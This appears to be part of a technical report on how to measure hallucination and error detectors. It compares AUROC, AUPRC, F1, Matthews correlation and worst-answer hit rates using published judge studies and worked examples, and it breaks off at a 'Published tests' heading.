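Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, go further and propose the Matthews correlation as the standard measure for binary classification. The detector with an AUROC of 0.90 and a Matthews correlation of 0.26 supports their distrust of AUROC. But the Matthews correlation needs a threshold, and a poor one can produce a low value even when the detector ranks answers well, so it can't replace AUROC for a researcher who is comparing scorers before choosing thresholds.

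### How SHAM-Bench uses F1

Two studies from 2026 made opposite choices, largely because they tested different kinds of system. Huang and Lane used F1 on incorrect tokens for SHAM-Bench because several of its detectors don't produce comparable risk scores, which AUROC and AUPRC require. They rejected balanced accuracy and macro-F1 because both give weight to the correct class, while the benchmark is meant to measure how well detectors find incorrect tokens.

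They did not use intersection-over-union because they thought it would add little. This measure is the number of tokens marked by both the detector and the annotators divided by the number marked by either, TP / (TP + FP + FN). It is the first ratio Gilbert proposed for tornado forecasts. It equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two measures always rank detectors the same way when each detector's score comes from a single set of counts. The rankings can differ when scores are averaged over responses. A detector with an F1 of 0.5 on each of two responses has a higher mean F1 than one with 0 and 0.95, but a lower mean intersection-over-union (0.33 against 0.45).

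SHAM-Bench appears to average F1 over responses. Huang and Lane report that Qwen3-4B had a mean F1 of 0.13 on responses without marked errors, and 0.67 when it reasoned before answering. F1 on such a response is 0 if the model flags anything and 0/0 if it flags nothing, so these means are possible only if 0/0 is counted as 1.

This convention gives detectors credit for marking nothing. Huang and Lane report that OLMo-3-7B-Instruct without reasoning rarely marked anything and missed most errors. Yet on the RAGTruth questions, where about 4% of words are incorrect, it scored 0.67, while GPT-5-mini with reasoning scored 0.60.

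Token F1 also penalises disagreement about where an error begins and ends. GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 75% of the incorrect passages in SHAM-Bench, but its mean token F1 over the six tasks was 0.50. At sentence level, where exact boundaries matter less, its F1 was 0.69. Which model led also depended on the unit. A model trained on RAGTruth scored higher than GPT-5-mini on tokens (0.52) but lower on sentences (0.64).

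### How the Lowest Span Confidence paper uses AUROC

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, tested a scorer that averages the probabilities a language model assigned to each pair of neighbouring words in an answer. The lowest average determines the answer's risk score. Their main measure is AUROC, which lets them compare this scorer with others that use very different scales. The scorer's mean AUROC over four models and four sets of questions was 0.80 or 0.79, depending on how they decided which answers were correct.

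They also report AUPRC for the 899 RAGTruth responses with human labels, 411 of which contain an error:

| Task | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a source text | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Summaries | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Describing structured data in words | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| All responses | 0.59 | 0.50 |

The scorer ranks responses no better than chance on both summaries and structured data, yet its AUPRC is three times as high on structured data as on summaries. This is probably because most of the structured-data responses contain an error, and a random scorer's AUPRC is about equal to the error rate. Over all 899 responses, random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.46, so the scorer's 0.50 is only a small improvement.

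The scorer from Qiao and colleagues looks even weaker when measured by recall at a 10% false-alarm rate. It caught 9% of the errors that the language model had written with high confidence and 15% of the other errors, while random scores would catch 10% of each. A user who could tolerate false alarms on one correct response in ten would therefore get little from the scorer on this dataset. This is hard to see from an AUROC of 0.59.

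AUROC also doesn't show whether a threshold chosen on one dataset will work on another. To test this, they chose the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to the other three sets. Over 96 transfers, mean balanced accuracy was 0.69 and the mean Matthews correlation was 0.38. The next best of the seven methods they compared, which needs six extra answers to each question, had 0.65 and 0.31.

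Even on a single measure, the way results are combined can change which detector scores higher. On FELM, a collection of 847 longer responses, the new scorer beats perplexity when the AUROCs of five subject areas are averaged (0.60 to 0.57), but scores lower when all responses are pooled (0.56 to 0.58). The paper's main FELM comparison uses the average over subject areas.

### Which measure serves which decision

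| Decision | Measure | Value for random scores or flags | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a scorer before its use, threshold and costs are known | AUROC | 0.5 | precision at a plausible threshold and error rate |
| Choose a scorer for someone who will check only the most suspect items | average precision | the error rate | precision among the number of items that person can check |
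| Choose a scorer when users will accept only a certain level of false alarms | recall at that false-alarm rate | the false-alarm rate | precision at the expected error rate |
| Choose a scorer when almost no error may get through | false-alarm rate at a recall of 95% or 99% | 95% or 99% | the number of items left to check |
| Compare flags when the aim is to find rare errors | incorrect-class F1 | about 2πq / (π + q) when flagging a share q | precision, recall and the F1 for flagging everything |
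| Compare flags when both classes matter and neither is the natural positive | Matthews correlation | 0 | the four counts |
| Compare flags when a missed error is about (1 − π)/π times as bad as a false alarm | balanced accuracy | 0.5 | precision |
| Compare flags when the costs of both mistakes are known | total cost of the mistakes | depends on the costs | the cost of flagging nothing and of flagging everything |

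## How well current detectors find rare errors

Studies that score the incorrect class separately show that language models used as judges often miss a large share of errors. The share missed ranges from 2% to more than 90%, depending on the judge, the task and the evidence available.

### Poor summaries in SummEval

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, tested whether language models could replace expert ratings of summaries. They used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three developers of summarisation systems and a group of crowdworkers had rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on four aspects. The study treated the developers' ratings as correct and counted a summary as unacceptable on an aspect if it scored 1 to 3.

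GPT-4 was among the best judges, and these are its results on the unacceptable class:

| Aspect | Unacceptable summaries | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 for flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 40.9% | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Relevance | 21.1% | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Consistency with the article | 9.6% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Fluency | 7.1% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

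(The last two columns are calculated from the others.)

GPT-4 did best on consistency, the aspect closest to hallucination detection. Its rates imply that, out of 1,600 summaries, it caught about 109 of the 154 inconsistent ones and wrongly flagged about 59 others. On fluency, it missed about 65 of 114 poor summaries.

GPT-4's F1 is higher for coherence than for fluency, but hardly better than the F1 from flagging every summary. Most of its coherence flags were right, but it flagged only about 25% of the summaries when 41% were unacceptable, so a developer who relied on those flags would seriously underestimate how many were bad.

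The paper's stated measure is F1 on bad outputs, but its main table appears to contain macro-F1. GPT-4's entry for consistency is 0.82, which is about the mean of its F1 scores on acceptable summaries (0.96) and unacceptable ones (0.69). Its entries for the other three aspects also match the mean of the two classes' scores. The gap between the table's figure and F1 on unacceptable summaries is largest for fluency, where the two are 0.72 and 0.47.

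The crowdworkers' macro-F1 for consistency was 0.47, the same as flagging nothing would score. Li and colleagues report the crowdworkers' F1 on inconsistent summaries as about 0.16, but the precision and recall in one of their charts give 0.11. Flagging every summary would score about 0.18, higher than either figure. The precision in that chart is 0.08, so the crowdworkers' flags were right slightly less often than random flags would have been.

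These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4 and the other judges, and the summaries are even older, from the 2021 SummEval dataset.

### Unsupported claims in long answers

Zheng and colleagues tested more recent models in the *EAVer* paper (September 2026), which compares ways of checking the claims in long answers. One test set has 22,532 claims from VeriFastScore, and the other has 6,954 human-labelled claims from FaStFact-Bench. Some models judged the claims without any search, while the older pipelines searched for evidence and used GPT-4.1 for the other steps. VeriFastScore and EAVer are also the names of verifiers trained for this task.

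The table shows macro-F1 and the false support rate (FSR, or 1 − recall) as percentages:

| Verifier | Search | Macro-F1, VeriFastScore | FSR, VeriFastScore | Macro-F1, FaStFact-Bench | FSR, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 49.5 | 89.2 | 54.3 | 89.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | no | 60.1 | 74.7 | 70.9 | 58.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 61.3 | 74.2 | 70.7 | 61.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 62.7 | 72.5 | 70.8 | 41.2 |
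| Claude Opus 4.8 | no | 65.1 | 68.8 | 72.2 | 42.1 |
| SAFE | yes | 63.4 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
| FActScore | yes | 64.8 | 56.6 | 64.6 | 47.4 |
| VeriFastScore | yes | 70.6 | 38.3 | 65.0 | 36.3 |
| EAVer, trained from Qwen3-8B | yes | 73.4 | 41.6 | 74.1 | 35.9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest macro-F1 of the models without search, yet it accepted more than two thirds of the unsupported claims on VeriFastScore. The labels count a claim as unsupported if the evidence does not confirm it, so some of those claims may be true, and a model that judges from memory cannot know what the evidence left out.

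Search helped in most cases. On VeriFastScore, GPT-4.1 marked 74% of unsupported claims as supported when used alone and 57% when used in the FActScore pipeline. But on FaStFact-Bench, the SAFE pipeline marked 66% as supported, more than GPT-4.1 did without search. Training and search together gave the largest improvement, cutting Qwen3-8B's false support rate from 89% to 42% on one test set and from 90% to 36% on the other.

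Several verifiers have a higher macro-F1 than another verifier but mark more unsupported claims as supported. On VeriFastScore, EAVer's macro-F1 is 2.9 points higher than the VeriFastScore verifier's, but its false support rate, the share of unsupported claims it marks as supported, is also 3.3 points higher. Claude Opus 4.8 has a slightly higher macro-F1 than FActScore, but its false support rate is 12 points higher. On FaStFact-Bench, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6 differ by only 0.2 points of macro-F1, but Qwen3-Max marks 59% of unsupported claims as supported, compared with 41% for Sonnet.

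The paper doesn't report F1 on unsupported claims alone or the error rates of its test sets. In EAVer's training data, 29.6% of the labels were "unsupported". If the share on VeriFastScore was 30%, the published figures imply roughly these values:

| Verifier | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 on unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| FActScore | 15% | 0.55 | 0.49 |
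| VeriFastScore | 20% | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| EAVer | 13% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 0.30 | 0.46 |

On this estimate, Claude Opus 4.8 flags few claims and is usually right about them, but its F1 is no better than flagging every claim would achieve. FActScore has a higher F1 than Opus, despite a lower macro-F1. If only 20% of the claims were unsupported, Opus's F1 would be about 0.41, compared with 0.33 for flagging everything. The comparison is rough because each verifier extracts its own claims.

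### Invalid feedback on student programs

Errors were much rarer in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study of programming feedback. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged all the feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the 5,973 comments from six of the models. Of these, 453 (7.6%) were invalid because they suggested something wrong or referred to code that wasn't there.

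Jain and colleagues treat valid feedback as the positive class, so their true negative rate is recall on the incorrect class. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most, 53.5%, but it also rejected more valid comments than any other judge. The following table converts these rates into precision and F1 on invalid feedback:

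| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge with 25% recall and 4% false alarms | 25% | 4% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 16.2% | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The two judges have nearly the same F1 but would suit different users. Gemini 2.5 Pro would catch about 242 of the 453 invalid comments and raise about 894 false alarms. The other judge would catch 113 and raise 221 false alarms. Accepting every comment would be right 92.4% of the time, which is more accurate than either judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be right about 81.5% of the time.

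The prompt may have made the judges more likely to accept the feedback, because it attributed the feedback to a teaching assistant and its worked example contained a valid comment. Jain and colleagues studied only this task and left other domains to future work.

### Warnings that never reached the gate

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent is in commercial use, but the test conversations came from a program that simulated customers. A language model scored each conversation, and a separate automatic gate passed or failed it. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the gate caught two of them (22%, 95% confidence interval 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none.

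These results mostly measure how the company had connected its software, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that judges accept too much. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. It never used the judge's scores. In one set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and all 125 passed the gate.

The judge also had no category suited to the shopping cart or order confirmation. It could score only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about the cart or confirmation under brand voice. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the zero reflects this setup more than the judge's ability to detect defects.

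The judge may even have flagged too much. When two annotators independently read 80 conversations, one or both found a defect in 16 of them, or 20%. At that rate, they would find a defect in about 44 of the 220 conversations, so at least 81 of the judge's 125 notes would be on conversations where they would find none. Some of those notes could still be right, since each annotator missed defects that the other caught. Without human labels for the same 220 conversations, nobody can calculate the judge's precision or recall.

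### How general the tendency to accept is

In *ChartJudgeBench*, models judged code written to reproduce or edit charts. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether answers were compatible with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Experts had labelled 1,098 of the 3,356 answers incompatible.

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) changed a fact in a set of source passages and had three models answer questions from the altered text. The same models then checked the answers against the original passages. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifiers used in training language models, includes figures for AceMath-7B-RM, which scores solutions to math problems.

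The table puts these results beside Gemini 2.5 Pro's on programming feedback:

| Judge | Material | Errors missed | Correct items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | code for reproducing charts | 91% | 2% |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | human-rights answers | 74% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | feedback on programs | 47% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | human-rights answers | 21% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | human-rights answers | 18% | 9% |
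| GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, pooled | answers with planted errors | 17% | 19% |
| GPT-4o-mini | human-rights answers | 10% | 11% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | mathematics solutions | 2% | 39% |

According to *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), many open models over-predict "accept", and LLaVA-Critic-R1 is an extreme case. AceMath-7B-RM instead tends to over-reject. It rejected 39% of correct solutions, although the wrong solutions in its test were artificially corrupted and may have been easy to recognise.

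The three judges that Selvam and Ghosh tested had advantages that many others lack. They could see the original passages, and each planted error contradicted a specific fact in them. About 56% of the answers repeated the planted error, so the test provides little evidence about the judges' precision when errors are rare. The judges flagged 19% of the answers labeled correct, but this probably overstates their false-alarm rate, because the labels covered only the planted error while the judges looked for any error. A human review of 25 apparent false alarms found that none were actually false alarms.

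Selvam and Ghosh also found no sign that a model missed more planted errors in its own answers than other judges did. Its recall was 0.5 points lower than that of the other two judges on the same answers, well within the margin of error. In *Verification Mirage*, by contrast, models were much more likely to accept their own wrong answers about medical images. A judge may be less likely to repeat its own mistake when it has a clear source text, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

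All four models judged the human-rights answers under the same instructions, so the differences in their results show that the choice of judge matters. The models also disagreed on 711 answers that experts had labelled partly compatible. GPT-4o-mini called 62% of these incompatible, while Fanar called 91% compatible. Fanar's provider blocked many requests, especially those with incompatible answers, so Fanar's figures cover fewer answers. Fanar missed three quarters of the incompatible answers it did judge, yet its weighted F1 was 0.82.

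Adding two compatible and two incompatible example answers to the prompt made Fanar, the most lenient judge, stricter. It detected 45% of incompatible answers instead of 26%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 3%. GPT-4o-mini became slightly more lenient, with fewer false alarms and more missed errors. The order of the four judges on the borderline answers stayed the same. Raad and colleagues conclude that a judge's leniency depends more on the model than on the wording of the prompt.

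Counts of mistakes can exaggerate or hide a detector's tendency to accept answers, because they also depend on how many answers are correct. GPT-4o-mini had almost equal error rates on compatible and incompatible answers, but it raised 252 false alarms and missed 112 errors because there were about twice as many compatible answers. In *OSReward* (2026), which tests judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a computer task, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one for the strongest judges. These ratios alone do not establish a tendency to accept, since a judge with equal error rates on both classes would also produce a ratio of three to one if three quarters of the tasks had failed.

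*OSReward* found that every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as a success, which made up about two thirds of all errors. The paper suggests telling judges to check explicitly that the task is complete, but it did not test this.

A judge's own knowledge may explain some of the contradictory results. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) tested two small judges, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B, on claims that a language model might learn from. With a source attached, Phi-4 accepted 99% of true new facts and Llama accepted 65%. Without a source, neither accepted any. By contrast, the models that judged without search in the *EAVer* comparison accepted many unsupported claims. Judges without evidence may accept what sounds familiar and reject what conflicts with their training, which would explain both results.

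The newest judges named in these studies, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, already have successors, which may miss fewer errors. But a more capable model is not always a better judge. Jain and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as excellent at writing feedback, yet it missed almost half of the invalid comments.

### Panels of judges

Using several judges seems an obvious remedy, but a majority vote can make recall worse. Suppose each of three judges catches 25% of errors, flags 4% of correct items and makes its mistakes independently of the others. An error gets at least two flags only 16% of the time. At an error rate of 7.5%, the possible rules compare as follows:

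| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 25% | 4% | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Flag if at least two of three judges do | 16% | 0.5% | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Flag if any of three judges does | 58% | 11.5% | 0.29 | 0.39 |

A majority vote increases recall only if the judges already catch more than half of the errors. Otherwise it mainly removes false alarms.

Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern with their 14 judges, whose majority vote caught only 19.2% of invalid comments. A "minority veto", which rejected a comment if at least four judges called it invalid, caught 30.9% and rejected 4.5% of the valid comments. Those rates give a precision of about 0.36 and an F1 of 0.33, slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose the four-vote threshold, so another task might require a different one.

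Even if a single vote had been enough to reject a comment, the judges would have missed more than a quarter of the invalid comments, because none of the 14 caught them. If each judge had independently caught 20% of the invalid comments, all 14 would have missed only about 4%. A single-vote rule could also have rejected up to 42% of the valid comments, since all 14 judges accepted only 58% of them.

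Judges miss many of the same errors, which limits what a larger panel can add. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models used as judges together carry about as much information as two independent votes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that the size of a jury matters less than how strongly its members' errors are related. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested small judges that could see the reference answer. Combining three of them raised accuracy by only 0.06 points from about 89%, and letting judges debate lowered it.

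The SummEval study averaged the judges' ratings instead of counting votes, and the benefit depended on which judges were in the panel. The table shows F1 on unacceptable summaries for the best judge in each group of three and for the group as a whole:

| Aspect | Best of three strong judges | All three strong judges | Best of three weaker judges | All three weaker judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
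| Relevance | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Fluency | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The strong panel (GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) gained only 0.02 or 0.03 over its best member, and the weaker panel (GPT-3.5, Prometheus 2 and Mixtral 8x7B) gained almost nothing. Li and colleagues chose the panels using results on the same summaries, so even these small gains may be slightly too high.

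A panel is more useful when the best judge isn't known. When judges rated consistency, the median F1 on unacceptable summaries was 0.44 for a single judge and 0.58 across all possible panels of three. The panel of all eight judges scored 0.66, below the best single judge's 0.69. A team with enough labelled errors to find that judge could therefore have matched the full panel with about an eighth of the model calls.

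## How to test whether a scorer finds the worst of several answers

A judge that misses half of all errors when it checks answers one at a time may still be good at picking the worst of several answers to the same question. This second task has no established name, so this report calls it "worst-answer detection". The closest published tests have names such as reranking, pairwise accuracy and best-of-N selection, and most measure something slightly different.

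### The procedure

1. Collect k answers to each question.
2. Have annotators label the quality of every answer without seeing the risk scores.
3. Run the scorer on every answer.
4. In each set, pick the answer with the highest risk score.
5. Count a hit if no other answer in the set has a lower quality label.

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of sets. Suppose a model has answered one question five times, and annotators have worked out what percentage of the claims in each answer is correct:

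| Answer | Claims correct | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.10 |
| B | 90% | 0.35 |
| C | 80% | 0.20 |
| D | 40% | 0.70 |
| E | 60% | 0.55 |

Answer D has the highest risk score and the lowest quality, so this set is a hit. The scorer put B and C in the wrong order, but that doesn't affect the result.

Four more invented questions show the other possible outcomes. Each cell gives the percentage of correct claims, then the risk score:

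| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 / 0.10 | 90 / 0.35 | 80 / 0.20 | 40 / 0.70 | 60 / 0.55 | hit |
| 2 | 90 / 0.15 | 50 / 0.60 | 85 / 0.30 | 55 / 0.65 | 95 / 0.05 | miss |
| 3 | 100 / 0.80 | 90 / 0.20 | 20 / 0.50 | 80 / 0.40 | 85 / 0.30 | miss |
| 4 | 60 / 0.30 | 60 / 0.75 | 90 / 0.25 | 95 / 0.10 | 85 / 0.40 | hit |
| 5 | 70 / 0.60 | 95 / 0.20 | 90 / 0.60 | 85 / 0.30 | 100 / 0.10 | half a hit |

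In question 4, A and B tie as the worst answer, so picking either would count as a hit. In question 5, the worst answer shares the highest risk score with a better one, so the scorer gets half a hit. The hit rate is 2.5 out of 5, or 50%. The test only compares answers to the same question, so a scorer can't raise its hit rate by detecting which questions are hard.

The result depends on how annotators define quality. An answer with 4 wrong claims out of 40 has more errors than an answer with 1 wrong claim out of 5, but a smaller share of errors. Neither the count nor the share measures how much each error matters. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, collected a language model's answers to 6,733 queries and had the model rewrite each answer twice, once leaving out the most important fact and once falsifying it. On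 queries with a single right answer, FActScore, which measures the share of an answer's claims that a source supports, averaged 82.6% for the original answers, 82.8% for those without the key fact and 76.6% for the falsified ones. If annotators label quality by the share of correct claims, an answer that gets the main point wrong can rank above one with two trivial slips.

### Chance levels and tied scores

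A scorer that picks at random from k answers finds the single worst one with probability 1/k. If m answers tie as worst, the probability is m/k. In the five questions above, chance is 1/5 for four of them and 2/5 for question 4, which averages 0.24. A chance-corrected score sets random picking to 0 and a perfect scorer to 1:

corrected score = (hit rate − chance) / (1 − chance).

In the example, this is (0.50 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.34. A negative value means the scorer does worse than random picking.

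Tied risk scores also need a rule. The simplest fair rule gives the scorer the result it would get on average by picking at random among the tied answers, which produces the half hit in question 5. A program that takes the first tied answer in the list can produce a very misleading score. Most of *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), tests whether scorers can find the one correct answer among four. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) uses a version of the data in which the correct answer always comes first. A judge that rated every answer 7 out of 10 would then score 100% if the program took the first tied answer, and 25% if it chose at random.

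Ties are common when judges give whole-number ratings. Averaging several ratings of the same answer can reduce them, as that study does with ratings from 1 to 10. The judge can also be shown all the answers together and made to choose, as in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of evaluation instructions for judges. A forced choice removes the ties but hides the cases in which the judge would otherwise rate the answers equally.

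Judges may also do better when they can compare answers. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2025), four small language models answered the same questions and then rated all the answers, and a program used the ratings to select the best. When the judges rated one answer at a time, the selected answers scored 59.7 on average over four sets of tasks. When they rated answers in overlapping groups of three, in both orders, the average rose to 66.8, though this method took about four times as long. Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to comparison, since judges tend to favour certain ratings when they see only one answer. But the grouped method also averages six ratings per answer instead of using one, and that alone would reduce ties and random error.

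### Why hit rates for different set sizes aren't comparable

A hit rate of 50% is no better than chance with two answers but well above chance with five. Correcting for chance removes only part of this difference, because a larger set also has more answers that the scorer could mistake for the worst one.

Imagine that the scorer picks its most suspect answer by lottery. Each correct answer has one ticket and the single incorrect answer has four. Against any one correct answer, the incorrect answer wins 80% of the time, whatever the size of the set. Its chance of beating all of them is 4 / (4 + k − 1):

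| Answers in the set | Chance | Hit rate | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

The scorer is equally good in every row, but its corrected score falls from 0.60 to 0.23. To compare results from sets of different sizes, an evaluator can shrink the larger sets by keeping the worst answer and a random sample of the others.

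### Questions with no incorrect answer

If 10% of answers are incorrect and errors are independent, 59% of five-answer sets (0.9⁵) contain no incorrect answers, 33% contain exactly one, and 8% contain two or more. If labels only distinguish correct from incorrect, all five answers in an error-free set tie as worst, so any pick counts as a hit. A random picker would then have a hit rate of 69%. If the evaluator counted error-free sets as misses, a perfect scorer could reach only 41%.

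The usual solution is to drop sets in which the answers are all correct or all incorrect. The remaining sets test only whether the scorer can find an error when there is one. In this example, a random pick from them would be incorrect about 24% of the time, slightly more than 20% because some sets contain several incorrect answers. But a real user doesn't know which sets are free of errors, and a scorer that always picks an answer will pick a correct one in all of those.

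A second option is to let the scorer return "none" when its highest risk score is below a threshold. Suppose it does so on 1,000 sets, of which 410 contain an error:

| Set | Names an incorrect answer | Names a correct answer | Returns "none" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an error (410) | 250 | 40 | 120 |
| No error (590) | 0 | 90 | 500 |

The scorer is right on 750 sets, or 75%, but always returning "none" would be right on 59%. Separate rates are more informative. The scorer names an incorrect answer in 61% of the sets that have one and raises a false alarm in 15% of the error-free sets, and 66% of the answers it names are incorrect. ProcessBench likewise measures accuracy separately on solutions with and without errors.

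The third option is to use graded quality labels. Five correct answers are rarely equally good, so almost every set has a worst answer and can stay in the test. But the worst of five correct answers may only be a little vague, and a scorer built to detect false claims can't be expected to give it a high risk score, so the test partly measures something other than error detection.

Dropping sets is best for comparing scorers, provided the evaluator reports how many it dropped. The "none" option suits a company that will act on the scorer's picks, because it counts false alarms. Graded labels make sense when the user will discard one answer from every set anyway.

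### Partial credit

The hit rate counts questions 2 and 3 equally as misses, although the scorer picked an answer almost as bad as the worst one in question 2 and the best of the five in question 3. Two other measures distinguish between these misses.

Pairwise ordering accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which the worse answer has the higher risk score, with ties counting as half. It uses every pair of answers to the same question that have different quality labels. Chance accuracy is 50%, however many answers each question has. When labels are only correct or incorrect, this metric is the within-question AUROC, pooled over all pairs.

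The quality gap is the quality of the answer the scorer picks as worst minus the quality of the actual worst answer, averaged over questions. A perfect scorer has a gap of zero.

| Question | Hit | Pairs in the right order | Quality gap | Average gap for a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 of 10 | 0 | 33 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 of 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 of 10 | 80 | 55 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 of 9 | 0 | 18 |
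| 5 | ½ | 8.5 of 10 | 10 | 18 |
| All | 50% | 83% | 19 | 30 |

A scorer can have decent pairwise accuracy without ever finding the worst answer. In a set of five, only four of the ten pairs include the worst answer, so a scorer that orders the other four correctly but rates the worst as the safest gets 60% of pairs right and no hits. The quality gap better reflects how serious the misses are, but a few bad picks can account for most of it. Here, question 3 contributes 16 of the 19 points.

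The way a pairwise measure treats ties can decide which scorer ranks first. *Ties Matter* (2023), a study of automatic translation metrics, compares several versions of Kendall's tau, which is based on the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. One version counts every tied score as a wrong order, so giving two translations the same score can only hurt a metric's result. Under another version, the top two metrics, GEMBA-GPT-4 and MaTESe, were among those that produced the most ties. The study proposes counting a tie as right when people also rated the two translations equal. Under that rule, MaTESe and the GEMBA metrics came 4th, 6th and 15th. The study also includes a baseline that predicts a tie for every pair, which is worth copying wherever correct ties earn credit.

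### Where the candidate answers come from

Each way of collecting answers gives the scorer some clue that has nothing to do with checking facts.

Answers from several models are easy to collect and usually vary in quality, but a scorer can do well by recognising the weakest model's style. On the MATH problems used by Chen and colleagues, Mistral 7B was right 26.5% of the time, and the average for the four models was 51.9%. A scorer that always picked Mistral's answer as the worst would pick an incorrect answer 73.5% of the time, compared with 48.1% for random picks.

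The same clue is present in the data from *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021), a paper that introduced a method for checking dialogue. Two dialogue systems replied in the same 544 conversations, and in 244 of these exactly one reply was inconsistent with the source text. The published totals imply that one system, MemNet, wrote the inconsistent reply in 166 of the 244. Always blaming MemNet would therefore give a hit rate of 68%, compared with 50% by chance. Any test with several models should report the hit rate for always naming the weakest one.

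Repeated samples from one model remove that clue and match what happens when a user presses "regenerate". They suit scorers that measure disagreement, because a single wrong answer stands out from four that agree. But if the model makes the same mistake four times, such a scorer will rank the only correct answer as the worst. Repeated samples also produce many sets in which the answers are all correct or all incorrect, which can't be used for this test. *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness* (Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) took five candidate summaries of each of 200 news articles from one summariser, and only 107 of the sets contained both a correct and an incorrect summary. The same summariser made errors in 26% of its summaries of other articles. At that rate, independent errors would have produced about 155 mixed sets.

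The third method is to damage a good answer deliberately. Every set then has a known worst answer, and nobody has to label thousands of claims. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, using a language model to insert errors in four steps. The main risk is that an inserted error contradicts the rest of the answer, so a scorer can catch it without knowing the facts. In their published example, the first altered version moves the adoption of the US Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, but still has Congress voting for independence "two days earlier, on July 2". Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that some alterations create contradictions and that others leave the meaning intact. They also report that people wrote all the errors in BUMP, an earlier collection of 889 altered summaries, because errors written by models were systematically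 different.

*RewardBench 2* includes both ordinary answers to its factuality questions and answers from models told to make subtle mistakes. Across the whole benchmark, 20 models contributed answers. Malik and colleagues kept a factuality answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably removes many of the errors that are hardest for judges to detect.

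Repeated samples from a company's own model are the most relevant test of a scorer meant to screen that model's answers. Answers damaged on purpose are more useful as a first check, since a scorer that can't find planted errors is unlikely to find natural ones.

### Published tests

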